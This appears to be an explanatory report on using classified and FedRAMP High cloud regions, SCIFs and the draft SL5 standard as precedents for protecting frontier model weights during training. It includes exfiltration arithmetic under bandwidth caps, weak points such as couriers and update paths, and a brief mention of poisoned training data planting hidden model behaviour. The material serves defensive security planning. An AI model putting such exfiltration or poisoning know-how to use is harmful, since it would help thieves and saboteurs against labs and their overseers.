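# Classified and FedRAMP High cloud regions as a precedent for high-security AI training hosting

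## Model weights, security levels and government cloud labels

The largest cloud companies run separate regions (groups of data centers) for the US government's sensitive and classified data. Government officials check these regions against written standards and issue a formal accreditation when a system or building meets them. Companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called labs, also hold files that foreign intelligence services would like to copy, and many train on computers they don't own. Some rent from neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation.

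Suppose a lab wants to train its next model in a neocloud's data center and keep the result from a foreign state. The neocloud has a government accreditation or expects to get one. What the lab can learn from that accreditation depends first on what the lab has to protect and who else can access it.

### What the lab has to protect

The main thing to protect is the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, gives two reasons for guarding them ahead of everything else a lab owns. One is that they contain the result of all the expensive work. Training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years and a reported $78 million, and a thief who has the weights can skip all of it. The thief would pay only for the computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece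 of one). Running the model also requires its architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but the thief might be able to work that out from the weights.

The other reason is that weights are easier to guard than the alternatives. An engineer can memorize an architecture but not a file of several terabytes, and defenders have a chance to notice or block a transfer that large.

A lab can encrypt a weights file on disk and while it crosses a network, but the weights are harder to protect during training. A cluster repeatedly runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The chips do this arithmetic on unencrypted numbers, because methods for computing on encrypted ones are far too slow. The cluster also saves checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights, so that the lab doesn't have to start the run over after a hardware failure.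 The training site therefore holds the weights in working memory and in storage for weeks or months, along with any keys that unlock the stored copies.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, lists training as one of four jobs that need direct access to the weights, along with inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning, and research into the model's internal workings. It calls for chips that decrypt data only inside themselves and shut out the rest of the server. Commercial chips go part of the way with confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data in use. But the standard notes that on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs some of that protection depends on a secure area in the server's main processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A lab that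 relies on these features therefore still has to trust anyone with physical access to the server.

### Who controls what in a rented cluster

In a rented cluster, the people who can open the servers work for companies other than the lab. The neocloud or its landlord runs the building, including the guards, doors, power and cooling. The neocloud buys, installs, repairs and discards the servers, GPUs and switches. It also runs the management network, which its engineers use to switch machines on and off, update firmware and reinstall systems. This network deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets because its controllers operate below the operating system, so an intruder there may be able to take over a machine without logging in to the lab's software.

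The lab supplies the training code and data, and it decides which of its own people can access the weights. Either party may run the software in between, such as the operating system, job scheduler and storage service. A lab runs most of this software itself if it rents bare machines, and leaves much of it to the host if it buys a managed service. The contract determines who is responsible for what, and a lab should get that division in writing before it asks about anyone's accreditation.

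The Defense Department has had to deal with the same layering. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) covers the case of a company that runs its software on a second company's cloud, inside a third company's data center, and applies its requirements to all three. The company that holds the government contract is responsible for the whole stack and inherits both the compliance and the failings of the companies beneath it.

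Under DISA's rules, an authorization covers one specific cloud offering, not the whole company. A neocloud could therefore hold an authorization for a government service in one state and rent a lab a cluster in another state that no assessor has visited. A data center also can't hold a DISA authorization by itself. For unclassified work, assessors examine the building as part of the cloud service that runs in it.

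DISA also leaves some of the work to the customer. A military customer must follow a separate guide and have its own official accept the risk of its particular use. A lab would be in the customer's position, and the host's accreditation would not cover the lab's staff, laptops or passwords. An attacker who steals a researcher's login may not need to breach the host.

### RAND's scale: which attacker can the system stop?

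"Secure against a foreign state" is too vague a standard to build to. RAND's 2024 study sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level to match each (SL1 to SL5). Each category includes the abilities of those below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the attacker definitions.

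| Level | Attacker to stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access |
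| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with vast infrastructure and state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

The budget figures understate the capabilities of the top two rows, OC4 and OC5. An OC4 team includes hackers, people who recruit human sources and people who carry out physical operations. It has legal cover and can intercept traffic on communications networks. An OC5 team has all this plus expertise years ahead of anything public. Each of the leading countries can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations it cares about most. "A foreign state" could therefore mean either of two opponents whose budgets differ a hundredfold, and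 a lab has to guess how high a priority it is for that state.

SL3 is more complicated for labs that rent their hardware. The insiders RAND describes are mainly the lab's own employees, such as a senior researcher with a grudge. In a neocloud's data center, the host's technicians have some of the same access, but the lab didn't hire them and doesn't supervise them.

To work out what each security level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each was for each category of attacker. RAND then assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly carry out the attack it blocks. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 attackers but feasible for OC4 or OC5 attackers, so a company with good commercial security may never have planned for them.

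The resulting lists, which RAND calls benchmarks, rest on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. When asked about SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow an OC5 operation. RAND's wording reflects this doubt. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attacker, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. RAND also says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. If a neocloud advertises "SL4", the label is a self-assessment unless the company can show who tested it and how.

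Labs use the RAND scale anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the companies' published safety policies, describes one developer that set its security target "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2". The review finds the phrase vague and objects that RAND doesn't assign a probability to the word "likely". The second objection seems fair, because a 60 percent chance of stopping an attack and a 95 percent chance would both count as likely, though a lab would pay very different sums for them.

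In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argued that operators could build SL5 sites with proven technology, but only for running finished models, and with fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access. Training is hard to do within those limits because researchers keep changing the code. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard is aiming for labs as a whole to reach SL5 in 2028 or 2029.

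### The government's labels: how sensitive is the data?

Government accreditation starts with NIST SP 800-53, a long catalog of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each control is a requirement on a matter such as who may log in, how a site screens visitors or how an operator checks its suppliers. No system needs every control, so other documents select from the catalog. For national security systems, which include classified ones, that document is CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems. It mostly tells an agency which NIST controls to apply, based on how much a system needs confidentiality, integrity and availability.

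Four labels matter most for a hosting decision.

| Label | Data it covers | Who grants it | Control catalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High (now Class D) | Unclassified federal data whose loss could cripple an agency or cost lives | A federal agency authorizes its own use; FedRAMP then certifies the service | NIST SP 800-53 |
| Impact Level 5 (IL5) | The Defense Department's most sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | DISA's authorizing official | NIST SP 800-53, through the FedRAMP baseline, Defense Department additions and CNSSI 1253 |
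| Impact Level 6 (IL6) | Classified data up to Secret | DISA's authorizing official | NIST SP 800-53, as CNSSI 1253 selects from it |
| Top Secret system under ICD 503 | Top Secret data, including sensitive compartmented information | An authorizing official in the intelligence community, always a government employee | Intelligence community standards; NIST SP 800-53 in at least one large cloud |

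FedRAMP assesses commercial cloud services for federal agencies' unclassified use. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) records that Classes A to D replaced the older tier labels in 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the new rules mandatory from January 1, 2027. Buyers will therefore see both "High" and "Class D" for a while. Under either name, certification gives agencies a standard package of evidence. FedRAMP does not accept risk for agencies, so each agency must still issue its own authorization to operate (ATO), the decision to accept the risk of using the system.

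The Impact Levels belong to the Defense Department alone, and they also involve two decisions. DISA grants the cloud service a provisional authorization, and then an official from the military customer issues an ATO for the particular use. DISA's guide covers classified information only up to Secret.

Above that, the governing document is Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued the current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, in October 2024. It covers any system that handles sensitive compartmented information (intelligence that only people approved for a particular compartment may see), along with systems of any classification that intelligence agencies run and mainly fund from the national intelligence budget. ICD 503 is therefore not itself a Top Secret label, and Amazon Web Services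 (AWS) cites it alongside IL6 for its Secret region.

ICD 503 does not specify a control catalog and leaves the intelligence community's chief information officer to set the standards. The original 2008 version allowed those standards to draw on NIST and the Committee on National Security Systems, according to Microsoft's *Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503*. AWS lists ICD 503 and Revision 4 of NIST SP 800-53 for its Top Secret cloud, while DISA uses the newer Revision 5.

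None of these labels specifies an attacker. DISA defines an Impact Level by the sensitivity of the information and the harm that would follow from losing it, without specifying an attacker's headcount or budget. RAND's definitions specify the attacker but not what the system holds. If a lab asks a neocloud whether it can stop an OC4 operation, "we're IL5" doesn't answer the question. It may still be useful evidence, since somebody chose those controls with real threats in mind.

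ODNI describes an authorization as a management decision to accept "a defined level of risk", so some risk remains by design. An official may accept equipment with high or critical remaining risk in a system whose breach would do severe harm, if they notify the chief information officer. In the May 2026 preview of its rules, FedRAMP wrote that its certificate classes are "unrelated to the overall security of a cloud service offering", because they differ in how much a provider must disclose and report.

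The government's scheme also has no category that readily fits a private lab's weights. They aren't classified unless the government has classified them. They also aren't normally controlled unclassified information, the category that much of IL4 and IL5 is meant to protect, because DISA excludes information that a private company keeps in its own systems and that didn't come from a federal agency. So no official has ruled on how sensitive the weights are or accepted the risk of storing them in a given building. A lab that rents an accredited cluster has to make both decisions itself, and the official who accredited the cluster probably never considered model weights.

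## How classified cloud regions are cut off from other networks

A classified cloud region that keeps foreign intelligence services away from the CIA's reports should also keep them away from an AI lab's checkpoints, because isolation works the same way whatever the files contain. But the lab has to be able to train a model inside the region, and the isolation makes the machines harder to maintain.

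### What Amazon and its rivals built

Amazon Web Services opened GovCloud (US-West), its first region for government customers, in 2011, for unclassified work. In 2013 it signed a $600 million contract with the CIA, known as C2S, to supply cloud services to the intelligence agencies, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). The first Top Secret region followed in 2014. AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. An air-gapped system has no connection to outside networks. Amazon didn't open the Secret region until 2017, because the intelligence agencies were the customers with a contract.

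Amazon has since added a second region at each level, mainly so that work can continue if one site fails. It announced Top Secret-West in 2021 and put it more than 1,000 miles from the original. The Washington Times (2025) reported on June 10 that AWS planned a second Secret region, Secret-West, and AWS announced the launch at its re:Invent conference that year. In AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025*, the Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, calls Secret-West a "highly resilient backup site".

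The other hyperscalers (the few very large general cloud companies) came later. Microsoft opened its Top Secret cloud to customers in 2021. In December 2022 the Defense Department gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, which covers every classification level. In 2024 Google announced Secret and Top Secret accreditation for an air-gapped version of its cloud, a package of hardware and software that a customer can run in its own building with no link back to Google. An air-gapped cloud therefore doesn't have to be a region on Amazon's scale.

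### Three degrees of separation

Providers call very different arrangements "isolated." A good way to tell them apart is to ask how a file on the internet would get into the cluster.

| Separation | What the region has to itself | How a file gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Accounts, login system and network addresses | Over an ordinary connection, if the software permits it |
| Physical | All of that, plus servers, switches and buildings | Over an ordinary connection, if the software permits it |
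| Air gap | All of that, plus control software, software repositories, monitoring tools and support staff | Through a special transfer system, or on a disc or drive |

GovCloud is logically and physically separate from AWS's commercial regions. AWS says that network and identity isolation makes it hard to move data between the two, but it also explains how customers can do so with an online copying tool run from the commercial side. Heise's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* reports that all three kinds of government region are physically separate from Amazon's commercial cloud. Having its own servers protects GovCloud against an attacker who rents space on the same machine as the target. Separate servers do much less against an attacker who steals an administrator's login, because a network path still exists and software controls what may use it.

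An air-gapped region has no network connection to the outside. In a normal region, when a customer requests a new machine, control software checks the customer's identity, finds free hardware and starts the machine. If any of those functions depends on a service elsewhere, the region stops working when it is disconnected. An air-gapped region therefore needs its own copy of all of them and its own staff to run them. For the Top Secret regions, AWS promises "complete physical and network isolation" and round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens.

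An air-gapped region still has network connections. AWS sells its Top Secret customers dedicated high-bandwidth lines from their own premises, and intelligence analysts need to reach the cloud from their desks. The air gap separates the region, the agencies' classified networks and every terminal on them from outside networks. A lab that wanted the same protection would have to isolate the computers its researchers use to reach the cluster, along with the GPUs. If even one engineer can check on a training run from an ordinary internet-connected laptop, the cluster isn't air-gapped.

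AWS calls its Top Secret cloud "air-gapped" but mostly avoids the term for Secret. The Secret region still belongs in the same category in terms of how files get in, because military software teams need a special transfer system to reach it from unclassified networks.

### How data crosses the gap

A cross-domain solution, as the government calls it, is a controlled interface for moving or viewing information between networks with different security rules. AWS's *What is a Cross-Domain Solution?* covers one-way transfer devices and data guards.

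A one-way transfer device, or data diode, commonly uses a single strand of optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software bug can make data flow backwards. Ordinary file transfer relies on the receiver to confirm what has arrived and request what hasn't. A diode prevents these replies, so the sender has to add redundancy or transmit everything more than once, and staff may have to find out some other way whether the file arrived intact.

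A data guard checks the content of each file against rules about permitted formats, hidden material and classification markings, then passes, blocks or holds the file. A person may have to decide on files that the rules can't settle.

A data diode makes a link one-way in hardware but does not check whether the files crossing it are safe. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advises against relying on a diode "with no additional security enforcement". The supporting measures it lists include malware scanners, detonation chambers (sealed test environments for running suspicious files), tools that look for data leaks and insider threats, and audit logs.

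Defenders of a classified network worry that incoming traffic may carry malicious code and that outgoing traffic may carry secrets. An AI lab would face both risks. It would need to bring in new code every day and terabytes of training data, and to send out test results, logs and, if it means to sell the model, eventually the weights. An inward-pointing data diode protects very well against theft because nothing can leave through it, but a lab with no other way to send data out could not deliver a product.

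Amazon runs its own transfer service, AWS Diode, which existed solely to support the US government when AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) came out. Customers can't install their own device in the region, because AWS doesn't allow customers' hardware in its data centers. This rule is sensible, but it means customers have to trust Amazon's account of how the gap works. A lab that wants its own engineers to choose, inspect and seal the device on the boundary would need a host with a different policy.

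In practice, people have carried a great deal of data across the gap by hand. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Will Mohseni, 2025) describes Defense Department teams burning CDs and carrying them from unclassified to classified machines. DISA approved a replacement for this method in Citadel, its software-building service, only in June 2025, more than seven years after Amazon opened a Secret cloud region. The replacement uses Amazon's cross-domain system and, according to ExecutiveGov's *DISA boosts DevSecOps support through software integration*, connects IL5 with IL6.

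### Updates, faults and delays

AWS has said little publicly about how it updates its own classified regions, but the general pattern is well known. Engineers write and test new code on an ordinary network. They package it with every library it needs, because the installer can't download missing pieces later. They scan the package for malware and sign it cryptographically so that staff on the other side can detect any change. The package crosses by diode or disc, and staff inside check the signature, try the update on a test system and install it. AWS designed its Diode service with such transfers in mind, and it can move compiled code for automated software pipelines as well as documents.

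The update path is also the obvious way in for an attacker. If someone corrupts a package before the engineers sign it, the corrupted version will pass the signature check. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on USB drives. Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything out, but a thief has to get data back across the air gap, so the gap still helps prevent theft after malware has crossed it.

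Diagnosing faults may be the hardest part of running an air-gapped region. In a commercial region, a failing machine sends logs and crash reports to the software's developers, who can often log in to investigate. Behind an air gap, those reports can't leave without review because they may contain fragments of secret data, and the developers may not have clearances. The staff inside have to find the fault themselves or describe it to an outside engineer, who tries to reproduce it on an unclassified copy of the system. F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks* says that most AI security and delivery tools also rely on online connections to check licenses, fetch updates and report their status. F5 sells products for this market and so has an incentive to stress the difficulty, but a lab can easily test the claim by disconnecting a small cluster from outside networks for a month and seeing what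 stops working.

Training would strain these arrangements more than most government work does. Hardware in large GPU clusters fails constantly, and the drivers and networking software change often. When a run slows down or its error suddenly rises, the cause could be a faulty chip, a driver or the lab's own code. Finding it may take people from three companies, who normally look at the same live data. In an air-gapped cluster, all of them need to be in the building, or at least at a terminal on the isolated network.

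There is no good public figure for how far the classified regions lag behind the commercial ones, but AWS publishes a list of the services authorized at IL6, so a customer can check whether a service has arrived. A lab would find it more useful to know when a particular generation of GPU will be available, with which driver, and how quickly security fixes reach the classified regions than to know the average delay. Slow updates leave known flaws open for longer. The air gap makes those flaws harder for outsiders to reach, but not for insiders.

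### How much AI hardware the regions hold

Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the government. It said construction would start in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with Nvidia hardware and Amazon's own Trainium chips. It didn't say how much AI hardware the regions already held.

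If each GPU needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, 1.3 gigawatts would run about 650,000 GPUs, plenty for a frontier training run if they were all in one place. But Amazon has six government regions, two at each level, and each consists of several separate data centers. An even split would give each region a little over 200 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 GPUs spread across its data centers. Amazon's announcement doesn't say how it will divide the capacity, and GovCloud, the unclassified part, could get most of it.

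It is hard to judge how much of the expansion Amazon has built. At Amazon's government conference in Washington on June 30, 2026, its public sector chief, Dave Levy, still described the 1.3 gigawatts as a goal, Washington Technology reported. Amazon's summary of the event mentions the $50 billion expansion but not what has been built. A lab shouldn't count on this capacity until Amazon gives a date and a location. Private labs may not be able to rent it for their own models at all, because the classified regions serve government work, which since that conference has included classified work that cleared contractors run on their own account.

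### Serving models and training them

Labs have run finished models in classified settings. Fortune (2026) traces one such arrangement to a 2024 deal in which Palantir, a software company with many military customers, and AWS provided the secure platforms and cloud services to host the AI. According to a February 2026 Reuters report republished by teiss, Anthropic was the only AI company whose models were available in classified settings, and only through third parties. That changed on May 1, when the Defense Department announced deals with Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others, according to *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026).

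In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing letting AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on classified networks had only answered questions and hadn't learned from the data. The training would take place in accredited data centers, after a trial with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the department would train copies of existing models.

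A copy of an existing model needs only additional training, which normally takes far less computing than building the model did. The plan would therefore do something like fine-tuning in a classified data center and leave frontier training where it is. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has also announced a cloud with AWS for Secret and Restricted Data, the category that covers nuclear weapons information (NNSA, 2026). It will host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, the department's program for AI in science. Those projects could involve training, but nothing in the announcement suggests a frontier-scale run.

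There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a frontier model from scratch in a classified region. Someone could have done it in secret, but the power and chips for such a run would be hard to hide, and the Pentagon would have had less reason to treat training on classified data as a new step. The government regions are a good precedent for guarding finished weights behind an air gap while people use the model. They also offer engineering methods for protecting weights during the months of training, when the weights are changing and researchers keep intervening, but no public example of a frontier training run.

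The models now running in classified regions were trained by labs on other networks and then copied into the regions. A spy can therefore try to steal the original, however well the copy is protected.

### The network in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues have drafted a standard intended for training from the start. It puts a lab's whole development effort, from research to internal use of the finished model, on one air-gapped network. This network can cover several sites, including city offices and data centers, but every room with access to it must meet their adapted version of the building standard for top-secret intelligence work. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the data.

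That network contains smaller zones called weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and the machines that need direct access to them. Only code that has been tested and carries a valid signature can run there. Researchers can't write code interactively in an enclave, which would change their work a great deal. When a training run goes wrong, for example, the engineer on duty can't try out fixes from a terminal, because each one must first be tested and signed. Experiments under looser rules, including those that AI models design and run themselves, happen in the outer network, where the code can't access the main weights.

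Data from outside stays in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until it passes screening. This resembles the government's inspection of incoming files, but the screening is harder because poisoned training data can be ordinary text that teaches the model a hidden behavior, while malware has to be a program or exploit one. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors can't stop a sophisticated attacker.

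The enclaves are also called air-gapped, but only loosely, because code enters and the model's answers leave through managed connections. Their protection against theft comes from a hardware-enforced cap on how fast data can leave, which an attacker can't raise even by controlling every server in the enclave. AWS, by contrast, advertises high-bandwidth lines into its Top Secret cloud, which agencies need for moving intelligence data. A cap would also do less for the agencies because much of what they protect is small, and a limit that would delay the theft of a model for months would let a report out in a second.

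### What a cap on outbound bandwidth does

The time needed to copy a file out is its size divided by the speed of the link. Two terabytes of weights are 16 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, the speed of a slow home connection, copying them out takes 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

The draft standard leaves each lab to choose its own cap based on the size of its model and the attacker it expects, so 1 megabit is only an illustration. The table shows how quickly the protection decreases as the link gets faster. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size by storing each number less precisely, a routine technique that usually makes a model only slightly less capable.

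| Outbound limit | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time after compression to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 4.6 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 gigabits per second | 2.7 minutes | 40 seconds |

Smaller models also take less time to copy out. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* estimates the size of frontier weights at hundreds of gigabytes or more, and a 300-gigabyte file would take 28 days to send over the 1-megabit-per-second link.

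Even 185 days isn't long for an OC5 attacker, who may have several years. To make stealing 2 terabytes of weights take three years, a lab would need to cap the link at about 170 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of three dial-up modems. A cap mainly gives defenders time to notice the theft. Under the 185-day cap, a thief who uses the whole link for months will crowd out the lab's own traffic, which should prompt someone to investigate. A thief who uses only a tenth of the link may go unnoticed, but would then need more than five years to copy the uncompressed file. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want labs to monitor the link and account for its bandwidth as well as limit it.

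How tight the cap can be depends on how much data the lab needs to export. A token of English text takes up about 4 bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second. If an AI agent writes 50 tokens per second, about 600 agents could send their full output to the outer network at once. A lab with 10,000 agents doing automated research would need 16 megabits per second, and at that speed someone could copy out the uncompressed weights in under 12 days. This is why the draft suggests discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers cross the boundary, and sending summaries in place of raw results. The draft also states its underlying assumption that the weights are much larger than the outputs a lab needs. If a future lab's exported text takes up more data than its model's weights, the cap would be of little use.

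Even with the cap, a thief who collects enough of a model's answers can train a second model to imitate it, and 31,000 tokens per second comes to 2.7 billion a day. The imitation would probably be worse than the original, but the thief wouldn't need to steal the weights.

### Why the cap keeps training on one site

Labs sometimes want to spread a training run over several data centers because no single one has enough power. Each site trains on different data, and the sites then combine their updates so that they all continue from the same version of the model. In the simplest method, every site sends an update about as large as the model's weights after every step. For a 2-terabyte model with a step every 10 seconds, each site would have to send 1.6 terabits per second, which is 1.6 million times the cap of 1 megabit per second.

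Engineers can greatly reduce this traffic. If the sites combine their changes only every 500 steps and compress each update to a quarter of its size, the average falls to 800 megabits per second, which an ordinary commercial line can carry. But a thief could copy the full weights over that line in less than six hours. Because an update contains changes to all the weights, any link that can carry updates often enough to be useful can also carry the weights out. Better compression would also help a thief send the weights faster.

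Thiergart and colleagues therefore keep each weight enclave in a single facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves. Their rules for cables between nearby buildings, which must run in hardened and alarmed conduit, suggest that a campus might count as one facility. Anything too large for the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. A drive the size of a matchbox can hold 2 terabytes, but moving drives between sites is slow. Sites that exchange drives once a day would combine their work 90 times in a 90-day run, compared with more than 1,500 times under the 500-step schedule above. They mention daily exchange as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and concede that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under the rule. Every drive also bypasses the cap by design, so couriers,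 their routes and the custody of the encryption keys would become obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service that has given up on attacking the network.

The government regions are less strict on this point. AWS copies data continuously between the separate facilities within a region, and customers can replicate it to a region 1,000 miles away, so a fire in one building doesn't destroy their work. An enclave in one facility lacks that protection unless the lab ships its checkpoints elsewhere on drives. Thiergart and colleagues list the single-facility rule as an open question because they aren't sure whether even several encryption devices in series can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states. If they can, the rule might be able to be relaxed. Otherwise, a lab that follows the draft needs a single site with enough power for the whole training run.

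## How the buildings are constructed and accredited

A lab that puts a whole training run on one site also has to protect the building, because an intruder inside could get around the network defenses by stealing a drive, hiding a transmitter in a server or tapping a cable. US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms or buildings that an agency has accredited under Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The directive, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), forbids agencies to process, store, use or discuss compartmented intelligence anywhere else.

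The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) compares modern secure areas to ordinary offices and laboratories with heavy doors, unusual locks and no personal phones. Most SCIFs are very different from data centers.

### From sponsor to accreditation

A company needs a government sponsor before it can build a SCIF and have it accredited, usually an agency with a contract that requires access to classified information, according to Adamo Security's *An overview of what's required for the construction of a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility*. A neocloud that wants to operate inside SCIFs, as CoreWeave plans to, has to find such an agency first. A lab that only wants to protect its own weights has no classified contract, so it lacks the usual basis for sponsorship.

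The head of the sponsoring agency can accredit the SCIF or delegate the decision to an accrediting official. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which contains the detailed building rules, tells companies to coordinate their security plans with this official before they design anything, order materials or sign contracts.

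The official and the company's site security manager start by assessing the site. They find out who occupies the neighboring buildings and may add protections if a country known for technical spying has diplomats nearby. They also look for "security in depth", meaning outer layers, such as a fenced compound with a controlled gate, that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before the intruder reaches the SCIF. The government's ratings of technical threats are classified, so a private company can't fully repeat this assessment on its own.

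The site security manager then writes a construction security plan, and the official must approve it before the company awards a construction contract. The plan covers who may work on the site, how to search them and how to protect the drawings. A government specialist also reviews the design for TEMPEST, the standards for stopping equipment from leaking data through electromagnetic and similar emissions.

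During construction, the site security manager inspects the work and reports any departure from the plan within three business days. Inside the United States, the builders should be American companies using US citizens, though permanent residents are acceptable. The official can approve others with extra precautions, and may also send construction surveillance technicians to watch for anyone planting a device. In the 1980s, the United States found that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new Moscow embassy, and it eventually had to replace the top floors.

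Before accrediting the finished space, the official reviews the TEMPEST evaluation, the operating procedures, the results of alarm and sound tests, and a long checklist. In the motion-sensor test, someone walks four steps at one step per second, and the alarm must go off in at least three of every four attempts. Because the official accredits spaces rather than products, a prefabricated room sold as "built to SCIF standards" still has to pass this review.

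If a SCIF falls short of a requirement, the accrediting official can approve an alternative that protects it equally well. Anything less needs a waiver. ODNI doesn't allow the accrediting official to grant one, so the agency head or another senior official must decide, based on a documented mission need.

After accreditation, the SCIF's security officer inspects it every year and sends the results to the accrediting official, who can also order inspections. Staff test the alarms twice a year. Since March 2022, accreditations have had to include any applicable expiration date, according to Adamo Security's *What's different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*. A lab renting a former SCIF should therefore ask for the current accreditation letter. If an agency has withdrawn the accreditation, the specification allows re-accreditation under the earlier standards only if less than a year has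 passed and the space has remained controlled at the Secret level.

### What the walls, alarms and shielding stop

A SCIF's perimeter includes its floor and ceiling as well as its walls. The walls must run from the true floor to the true ceiling, which matters in a data center, where an intruder might otherwise crawl under a raised floor. The basic wall is only three layers of gypsum board on studs, and a person with a power saw could probably get through it in minutes. For more exposed rooms, the specification adds steel mesh or half-inch plywood. The specification's rules for SCIFs abroad treat these reinforced walls as providing five minutes of protection against forced entry.

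The time guards have to respond to an alarm depends on how the SCIF stores classified material. In closed storage, staff lock everything in approved safes when they leave, and guards have 15 minutes to respond. In open storage, material stays out, and guards have five minutes, or 15 if the site has security in depth. A running GPU cluster can't go into a safe, so a training hall would count as open storage.

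A fifteen-minute response gives a thief more than enough time to pull out a drive. It makes more sense if sensors on the outer fence raise the alarm well before anyone reaches the hall, but the specification accepts a fence with a controlled gate as security in depth even without sensors. A lab should want the five-minute response whatever kind of fence it has, and should encrypt its checkpoints so that a stolen drive is useless without the key.

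Door switches and motion sensors inside the SCIF protect it when nobody is there. The system must have 24 hours of backup power and an encrypted line to the monitoring station, so cutting the electricity or faking an all-clear signal shouldn't defeat it. More than one false alarm in 30 days triggers a technical investigation. If the sensors fail, cleared staff must occupy the room or guards must watch it from outside until the sensors work again.

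Soundproofing stops people outside from overhearing conversations. At the basic level, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. According to the specification, the acoustic rules aren't meant to stop deliberate technical interception, so the Security Industry Association's article overstates the protection when it calls a properly built SCIF immune to the most sophisticated eavesdropping. Soundproofing matters little in a noisy GPU hall where nobody discusses secrets, but it would matter in the lab's control room.

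Openings for air and utilities could let in a person or let out a signal. Air openings larger than 96 square inches need steel bars or mesh, unless they are too narrow to climb through. The barrier also needs an inspection port so that staff can check that nobody has cut it. Electrical power should enter at one point. Staff label every communications cable and remove or ground spare wires, since an unused wire could carry a signal out. They must also list every outside connection to the cooling, lighting and power controls. A data center may have many such connections because equipment suppliers like to monitor their machines remotely.

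TEMPEST covers the faint radio and electrical signals that computers give off. These signals vary with the data being processed, and a nearby listener can sometimes reconstruct part of that data. Under the current specification, not every SCIF needs a metal shield. The TEMPEST specialist calls for one when the signals would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the surrounding area that the operator can check for eavesdroppers. A data hall in the middle of a large fenced campus may therefore need less shielding than an office that shares a wall with another tenant.

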